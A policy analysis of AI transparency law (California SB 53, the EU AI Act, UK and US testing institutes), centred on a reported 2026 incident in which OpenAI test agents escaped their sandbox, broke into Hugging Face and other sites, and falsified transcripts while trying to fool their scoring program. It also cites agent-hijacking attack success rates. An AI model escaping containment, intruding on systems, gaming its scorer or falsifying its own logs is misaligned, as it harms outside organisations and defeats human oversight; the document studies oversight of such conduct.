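The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so companies can challenge a disclosure law as compelled speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), however, the Supreme Court allowed a state to make businesses disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. A developer could argue that SB 53 requires more than factual, uncontroversial disclosure. An assessment of whether a model might help kill 50 people is partly a prediction, and experts disagree sharply about such predictions.

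Two 2024 rulings from the federal appeals court that covers California make compelled speech a serious objection to SB 53. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court blocked a rule that made online companies assess how their services might expose children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it sided with a social media company that objected to reporting how it handled hate speech and misinformation. The assessments in *NetChoice* were for state officials, not the public, so California probably can't defend SB 53's confidential reports on confidentiality alone. In December 2025, xAI brought a compelled-speech challenge against a separate California law that requires developers to describe their training data.

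The best reply is that the two blocked rules required companies to give opinions about other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 requires a company to describe tests of its own product. That is closer to making a carmaker publish crash results. The company also chooses its own risk thresholds and wording. This defence is strongest for test results and incident reports, and weaker for broad judgements about catastrophic risk. A legislature worried that courts might block its law could ask for fewer predictions and more scores and dates, which would also be easier for officials to check.

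### Sharing reports between governments

SB 53 lets California share incident reports and employees' reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. This permission does not mention the summaries about internal models, which another provision restricts to staff with a specific need to know. If a summary showed that an unreleased model was exceptionally good at hacking, California would have no clear authority under SB 53 to send it to the federal officials who defend the country's networks.

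There is a good reason for the restriction, since each additional office that holds a copy of a summary is another place it could be stolen from. A company may also write more candidly for a few readers. But the legislature could have let officials weigh these risks case by case, as it did for incident reports, which raise the same concerns.

New York can share reports more freely than California because its AI office may send them to other government bodies. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, and *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sending reports securely to other states through an existing platform for financial regulation. This would avoid building a new system, but California would still be restricted in what it could send back.

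SB 53 also lets a developer follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's if the Office of Emergency Services decides that the federal rule is at least as strict. This would spare companies from reporting the same incident twice. But the federal rule need not require any report to California, so the state could depend on the federal government to tell it about an incident at a company in California.

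## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

SB 53 had been in force for six months when OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI was running the test with some of its usual safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research prototype that only a few staff used and that it never meant to release.

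The harm was limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to Hugging Face, the intruders accessed five customer datasets and no other customer-facing material. But supporters of disclosure laws had worried about this kind of event, in which an unreleased model escapes its developer's control and outsiders cannot see it happening.

### Who knew what, and when

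| Date in 2026 | Event | Who then knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission and leave messages for one another | One OpenAI team |
| June 27 | A security alert leads back to the hacking tests | OpenAI's on-call responders |
| July 5 | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service | OpenAI's security team |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, by July 16 at the latest |
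| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a breach by an AI agent | Everyone, but not whose agent it was |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the breach to its own tests | Both companies |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | Everyone |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | Everyone |

OpenAI had several warnings, but different people received them. In June the on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to stop. In July the security team repaired the service, told its supplier about the flaw and let the tests resume two days after the discovery. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the leaders handling the July problem did not see the significance of the agents' messages, which another team had noticed nearly six weeks earlier.

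On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found that the intrusion came from its own test. By then Hugging Face had called the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI says an alert from its own monitoring on July 19 led to the discovery, but California's attorney general says the company claims it learned of the problem from Hugging Face.

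On either version, OpenAI did not know about the attack between July 11 and July 20, so it was not concealing it, and a duty to report could not have made it disclose the attack any sooner. By contrast, OpenAI employees knew about the earlier warnings at the time. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that the public first heard about the May activity when OpenAI staff spoke at the Black Hat security conference.

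Later in July, OpenAI said that its agents had compromised credentials on four other platforms. Its August report still does not name one affected company, which it calls "Organization 1". Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, notes that Reuters later tied OpenAI to a separate incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the May incident.

### What METR's investigators could see

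OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate, though no law required it to. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee on contract to METR spent six days at the company over three visits. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work, which included the agents' raw written reasoning. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the material.

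METR's 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had joined the exchange of messages and about 700 had taken part in the attack. It also concluded that the models were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program, correcting OpenAI's July statement that they were looking for the answers. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the reason for the attack.

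OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the May warnings and the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. The investigation also did not cover OpenAI's response or planned fixes. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers did a good job but that their report barely covered "OpenAI's organizational failures". METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims, so readers must rely largely on OpenAI's own account of what it knew in May.

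OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that no other industry would call such a report independent. METR concedes that, while editing, it was aware of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future.

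The objection is right about METR's bargaining position but too harsh on its findings, many of which embarrass OpenAI. METR also got more data by pressing for it. It pointed out gaps after each of its first two visits, and OpenAI invited it back both times, finally with a fuller set of transcripts. METR had so much material that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable". The narrow scope is the more serious limit, because an invited investigator cannot insist on extending the investigation to May.

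### Did state law require a report?

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial loss was limited, so the only category of critical safety incident that could apply under SB 53 was a model deceiving its developer. The legislature had amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that actually result in harm (California State Assembly, 2025).

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides the deception category into three elements, and an incident must meet all three. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition, so an incident that qualifies in one state should qualify in the others once all three laws are in force.

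The agents arguably deceived OpenAI by getting around its restrictions and then trying to pass its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

METR's report later supplied much of the missing evidence. Agents extensively researched how to falsify or delete the transcripts of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small but successful falsifications. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program rather than a security team, but the program belonged to OpenAI, whose staff would need accurate transcripts to monitor the agents. This element now looks much easier to satisfy than it did in July.

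The deception category of reportable incidents in California's AI law excludes deception that happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes this to exclude the whole incident, because the models were undergoing a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking against assigned targets and, as far as they know, did not plan for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the wording better. On KQED's reading, a developer would owe no report under this category for anything a model did during a safety test.

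The incident must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest element to meet. Almost any improvement in a model increases the possible consequences of its actions, and a break-in with no injuries and little financial loss falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The opposing case is also reasonable, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. But the definition sets no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. If the models had been capable of such an attack for months, a lawyer could argue that the incident revealed an existing risk rather than an increase.

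Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They also find the test badly designed, because a company often cannot tell whether an event involved deception or a higher risk without the investigation that an incident report is supposed to prompt.

### Did OpenAI file one?

There is no public evidence that OpenAI filed a report under SB 53, and the office that would have received it thinks none was required. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI might have filed a report anyway, but the public would not know because such reports are confidential. According to KQED, a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but those communications may not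 have included an SB 53 report.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Snow gave the state's view 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified transcripts. It is not known whether the office has reconsidered.

A report about the Hugging Face attack would have given California very little new information. If the 15-day reporting period began on July 20, when OpenAI recognised its role, the report was due on August 4, two weeks after the company had announced the incident publicly. The law also requires less detail than OpenAI's announcement contained.

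More information was probably lost in the incidents that never became news. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, by the complaint's count, the company had publicly disclosed 27 of them.

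### Widening the duty to report

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on whether an event is likely to change what officials or the public understand about the risks. A company would report unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control and theft of a model would count even if nobody was harmed.

Under that standard, OpenAI would have had to report the agents' takeover of an internal service, which it found on July 5, as a security failure. The report would have been due on July 20 under California's 15-day deadline, a week after the attack ended. It would have been due on July 8, three days before the attack began, under the 72-hour deadline that New York and Illinois will apply from 2027. If the late-May activity had been reportable, even the 15-day deadline would have fallen about a month before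 the attack.

An early report would have helped only if it had conveyed the danger. On July 5 OpenAI's responders recognised that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, but the leaders in charge missed the significance of the agents' messages. A report might therefore have described the break-in and left out the coordination behind it. The state office also had no power to stop the tests. A reporting requirement would more likely have helped inside OpenAI, because a company has to collect what its different teams have seen to decide whether it must report, and OpenAI had not done this before the attack.

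Arnold and Llerena also want transparency laws to focus less on released products and more on unreleased models. OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that led the Hugging Face attack, so the duty to publish a report at release would never have applied to it.

They would also give regulators investigative powers, because nobody can list in advance every fact that will matter. After this incident, outsiders wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have alerted it. METR could address some of these questions but had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response. A regulator with investigative powers could have asked all of them without OpenAI's agreement.

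### The incentive not to look

A wider reporting duty could discourage careful risk assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company that must report only what its risk assessments find gains by doing them badly or skipping them if no rule sets a minimum standard. Polinsky and Shavell's work on product risks points to the same danger.

Incident reports also depend on how closely a company monitors its agents. OpenAI found much of what it disclosed in August by reviewing old transcripts with better monitoring methods than it had used at the time. Suppose agents at two hypothetical companies each break out of their test environments 100 times in a year. One company monitors closely and reports the 80 cases it finds, while the other barely monitors and reports the ten it finds. Both have obeyed a law that covers only what they discover, but the careful company appears eight times as dangerous.

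Minimum testing and monitoring duties would reduce this advantage. They would have to be specific enough to enforce without tying companies to methods that soon go out of date. A requirement to keep complete records of what agents do, stored where the agents cannot change them, might stay useful longer than a list of approved tests.

Arnold and Llerena also suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that officials learn about problems without punishing whoever found them. This would work for tracking trends, but it fits badly with their proposal for investigative powers, because an official who reads about an alarming incident needs to know which company to investigate.

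### The cost of too many reports

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The concern about too many reports is reasonable. A few months earlier, METR had found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. One model, asked to update a web app, took a screenshot of a fake version instead. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July hacking tests, so if every attempt to cheat were reportable, a single round of tests could overwhelm a small state office. Reporting would also take engineers' time away from containing the problem.

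A narrower rule could require a report whenever an agent gets into a system it has no permission to use. Officials could check this without deciding whether a model meant to deceive anyone. OpenAI's 80 or so admitted losses of control give a rough idea of the workload, though some may not meet this definition. If a specialist spent a full day on each, 80 reports would take 16 working weeks, which California could afford to fund.

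Arnold and Llerena propose other ways to limit the burden, including periodic reports for less urgent matters and a brief initial notice followed by a full account once the company has dealt with the emergency. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may not need rapid reporting. They seem right about the full account, but the first notice needs to be fast because a company under attack needs to know within hours that the intruder is another company's test, as do any other organisations the agents might reach next.

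### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

State attorneys general had broader legal powers than the office that receives incident reports, and they soon used them. In August, a coalition of states wrote to OpenAI demanding transparency about the incident, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Alabama then began investigating whether the company had broken consumer protection law, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the state had sent a subpoena. Fifteen Republican attorneys general, led by Iowa's, also told OpenAI to preserve evidence, according to Lena Park of the news site Forkast.

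California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes a subpoena seeking more details about the security and risks of OpenAI's models. Bonta served the subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53.

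The suit seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, though the court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants orders that would force OpenAI to change how it works, and these could matter much more than the penalties.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has so far answered the state's subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and has refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively and that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge every major laboratory has identified. If the state's account is accurate, METR learned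 more about the agents' behaviour in six days by invitation than the state did in nearly seven weeks by subpoena. But METR, unlike the state, had accepted OpenAI's limits on what it could examine.

The lawsuit may also make other companies more reluctant to investigate themselves. OpenAI gave officials its count of incidents, and that count is now evidence against it. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed unauthorised access by their own agents since July, but a developer that has disclosed nothing might conclude that it was right to stay silent. A legal duty to disclose that applied equally to all developers would weaken that incentive.

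### Calls to strengthen SB 53

In August, OpenAI said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). By August, it had published much more about its failures than most rivals had about theirs, so it may also have had a commercial reason to want the same rules for everyone.

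Scott Wiener's view changed too. In July he told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the vetoed bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The order cannot change the statutory definition of a critical safety incident, and it is unclear whether the legislature has amended that definition since the attack.

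## The European Union's power to demand information

OpenAI did report the Hugging Face attack under one AI law, the European Union's 2024 AI Act, by filing an incident report with the EU's AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, and oversees general-purpose models under the act. Unlike the California office that receives incident reports, it can demand documents and test models itself, and the Commission can fine companies that refuse or give false answers.

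### What developers must tell Brussels

The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The AI Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53 and in Biden's order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Companies set aside computing power before a training run, so the notice can arrive well before anyone has used the model.

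The developer must also keep a technical file on the model's architecture, size, training method, data, training compute and evaluation results. OpenAI left most of these facts out of its GPT-4 report. But the AI Office sees the file only if it asks. The public gets only a summary of the training data, and many developers have published a sketchy summary or none, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports.

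Unlike Biden's order, the AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. A company therefore cannot lawfully avoid learning about the risks of such a model by not testing it. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay".

The Commission can request information, get access to a model to evaluate it, and tell a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the EU market. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can also be fined for giving incomplete or misleading answers and for refusing access to a model. A company with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million, while the maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million.

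Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had noted during the negotiations that the delay would not directly affect them.

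### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act leaves a lot undefined, including what "without undue delay" means. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, fills in many of the details. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and those that don't sign must show it some other way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. The major Chinese developers were also missing from the list that the Commission published in August 2025.

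The code gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI connected the Hugging Face breach to its own tests on July 20, so its report was due by July 25, ten days before any report to California would have been. The report must also contain more than California requires, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists safeguard failures and any related patterns the company noticed in its monitoring, such as near misses.

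The code's most informative document is the Model Report, which a signatory must give the AI Office when it places a model on the market. In it, the company describes the model's abilities, explains why it considers the risks acceptable and gives detailed evaluation results, including random samples of what the model did in tests. EU officials can compare those samples with the company's conclusions, which California's officials cannot do with the summaries they receive.

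Kwon and Casper find that for a model kept inside the company, regulators mainly get the Safety and Security Framework, a "high-level description" of how the company handles risk in general. If a developer sells one model and keeps a stronger one for its own researchers, the AI Office would have a detailed report on the weaker model and might have nothing specific on the stronger one.

| Information | Model on the EU market | Model used only inside the company |
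|---|---|---|
| Notice of crossing 10^25 operations | Within two weeks | Disputed |
| General framework | Yes | Yes, if the company also sells a covered model |
| Model Report | When the model reaches the market | No |
| Serious incident report | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Included in the code, but disputed under the act |
| Documents and model access on demand | Yes | Disputed |

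The code requires evaluations throughout a model's life, including when the company gives it new tools or much more computing power. But the company decides whether a change is big enough to undermine its earlier safety case, and it can keep the results to itself until the model goes on sale.

### Does internal use count?

The disputed entries in the table depend on how the AI Act treats internal deployment. The act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model plus the software and tools that make it usable. It applies to companies that put a system "into service", which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. Kwon and Casper read this as covering a company that connects a model to its private code and has staff work with it.

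However, a frontier developer's main duties concern models, and the act's scope clause refers only to placing models on the market. Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, acknowledges that a company could cite this wording to argue that using a model internally does not trigger these duties.

Each side can also find support in recital 97, part of the act's introductory explanatory text. It treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It exempts purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others, but states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

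The Commission's guidelines use a similar test. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the guidelines count a model as placed on the market if the company uses it in internal processes essential to providing a product or service. This would seem to include a model that writes much of the code for the company's next commercial model, but probably not a prototype that a few employees test for hacking ability. The guidelines are not binding, though Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* expects the Commission to base its enforcement on them.

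Two research exemptions also apply. The first covers systems built solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper argue that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify. The second covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the second exemption applies to a model that escapes a supposedly closed test and attacks a real company.

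The Commission told MLex that internal use "might" amount to placing a model on the market and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty". The Commission is firmer in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), where it says that developers' duties run from the start of a large pretraining run until the model is retired. This works well for models that a company later sells, but it does not settle which duties apply to models the company never intends to sell.

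Location may also matter. A company whose employees in Dublin use an internal model every day is using it in the EU, but the "own use" argument is much weaker if only a team in San Francisco uses the model. The broad reading fits the purpose of the act better, but a determined company could contest it on several grounds.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack even though the model mainly responsible was an unreleased prototype. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, also took part. Sol's involvement may have made the duty to report clearer. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, considers the attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

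### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with private talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", and reserves formal powers for when they are not sufficient. Outsiders cannot see what companies reveal in these talks, so the public record probably understates how much the office knows.

The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests, many of them about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the safety questions covered protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators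 and monitoring of released models. Some of the leading developers received no request at that stage because the office was already in close contact with them.

In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has not named the companies. She has said that the office is asking whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, a question about testing as well as finished products.

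The office has had less success with incident reports. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had in May targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the claim that they had looked for security flaws to exploit. The act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it, so OpenAI may not have violated it.

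Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the hijacking of the German website. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that a report existed, but Euractiv later wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Commission has not said when it received any report.

As of early December, the Commission has not announced any fines or compulsory evaluations of frontier models. European officials are testing some models anyway. Cornelißen reports that by September 10 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos by June, before the AI Office had the power to compel access.

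Staffing limits how much the office can do with the information it collects. In June it had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work*). Stan counted 36 people in the unit that uses the new powers, or about one for each company that received a request in August. Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people. Even if all 38 joined that unit, it would have 74 people, less than half of the 160 supervisors that a report cited by Lawfare recommends by 2030.

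The office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who can alert it to systemic risks. The panel held a special meeting on October 9 about loss of control and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission.

### Can a foreign regulator correct the gap?

Most frontier developers are American, so the EU's influence over them comes mainly from its market of about 450 million people. A developer that wants those customers has to answer the AI Office's questions, regardless of its home country's laws. The OpenAI report is evidence that this can work, because the company gave the EU an account of an accident that California officials did not think state law required it to report.

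But Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) explains that a company supplying a model to others can avoid the AI Act's duties by clearly prohibiting the model's distribution and use in the EU. Companies have delayed or withheld products there before. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after its American launch, and in 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 image models excluded people and companies based in the EU. Privacy law influenced those decisions more than the AI Act did.

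A delay would especially weaken the Model Report. If a company released a model in the US in January and in the EU in July, its report could reach Brussels six months after American customers started using the model. But the company would lose European sales to its rivals during the delay.

Keeping a model internal is a harder problem, because the company loses no expected European sales. The EU's leverage is therefore strongest over released models, which outsiders can already test. It has some indirect leverage over internal models, because a company that sells any covered model in the EU has to explain its security and its general framework, and its employees can use the AI Office's confidential whistleblower tool. Their tips could help officials identify which model to ask about and so avoid the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe.

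The threat of a ban has limited force. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or recall a model and fine the developer for refusing, but a model whose weights have been published would remain available online. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could also shut down the offending model and switch to another.

### Confidentiality and sharing with other countries

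Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure what they hold. Members of the Scientific Panel sign confidentiality declarations. Draft procedural rules would also let companies under investigation see the Commission's file only through outside advisers (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). This would help keep one developer's staff from reading another's secrets.

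Article 78 also allows the Commission and EU member states to share confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, provided a confidentiality arrangement with the other country guarantees adequate protection. There is no public sign of such an arrangement with the US for frontier AI, and the politics are difficult. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described Virkkunen calling for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies while the US resisted international regulation.

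An AI developer could make it easier for authorities to share an incident report by signing a waiver, as merging companies often do so that American and European competition authorities can discuss their documents. Without a waiver or a sharing arrangement, the AI Office could hold the fullest official account of an accident in California but be unable to show the confidential parts to officials there.

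## The UK and US institutes that test models

The UK and the US each have a government office that tests frontier models, often before their public release. Unlike the EU's AI Office, neither can compel a developer to cooperate, so both depend on their technical skill and the companies' consent.

### Why governments need their own testers

A government office that receives a system card has to take the results on trust if none of its staff can run the tests. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), written before any of the disclosure laws existed, urged governments to measure AI systems themselves. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that otherwise the information asymmetry between governments and companies would widen, new systems would surprise policymakers, and lawmaking would be "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed". They also expected companies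 to fill the gap by funding measurements that suited their own interests. Clark worked at Anthropic, one of the companies whose systems such an office would measure.

They wanted governments to do much of this work in-house, because the staff would learn to analyse advanced technology and could then advise other departments. One of their examples was a 2019 test of more than a hundred facial recognition systems by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST found significant differences in how well the systems worked for different demographic groups, and published 1,200 additional pages of technical analysis.

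Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could learn enough from published research and products anyone can buy, and they explicitly did not ask for privileged access to companies' information. That was reasonable in 2021, but developers have since published less and kept strong models to themselves for weeks or months. A government that wants to know about those models now needs privileged access.

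Government testers can choose a harder test than the one a company reported. In January 2025 the US institute studied agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email make an AI agent work for an attacker. The strongest existing attack in a standard test succeeded 11% of the time against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the strongest attack the testers devised succeeded 81% of the time. A company could have truthfully published the 11% figure, and an official who only read company reports would have had no reason to doubt it.

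Testers also choose a computing budget. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the UK institute cautioned that estimates of a model's cyber risk depend on that budget, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Suppose a model breaks into a certain system on 2% of attempts. A tester who makes ten attempts has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed at least once, while one who makes 200 has a 98% chance. The longer test is more useful because an attacker who doesn't mind failing can also keep trying.

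People who have run such tests also know what a report should contain, and notice when a company leaves out the number of attempts or the tools it gave the model. They could have asked Anthropic how many employees answered the survey behind its fourfold productivity figure.

### The two institutes compared

The UK and US governments each set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June.

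| | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | A government department | NIST, part of the Commerce Department |
| Power to compel access | None | None |
| Funding | About £66 million a year in 2025, with an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Fewer than 200 in total |
| Pay | Mostly £65,000 to £145,000 for technical recruits in 2025 | Most federal pay scales stop just below $200,000 |
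| Tests | More than 30 models by March 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |

The British staffing and testing figures come from the annual report of DSIT, the science and technology department that ran the institute in 2025–26. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million. The American staffing figure comes from The Next Web and does not separate technical staff from other staff. The test counts are not directly comparable either, since one model can go through several evaluations.

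Even with those caveats, the UK has spent much more on this work than the US, although most of the leading developers are American. The British institute's salaries are far below what those developers pay, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with bringing top technical people into government. Part of the attraction is influence, and the AI Security Institute's August 2026 job advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, offered applicants "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office.

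### The May 2026 agreements

The US institute, now called CAISI, signed its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

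Under the agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the companies. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that experts from other agencies may take part and that some of the models CAISI had already tested were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. When a model refuses to help with a weapon, the tester learns only that the safeguards worked. With the safeguards off, the tester can see what help the model can give, and so what a thief who stole the weights could get from it.

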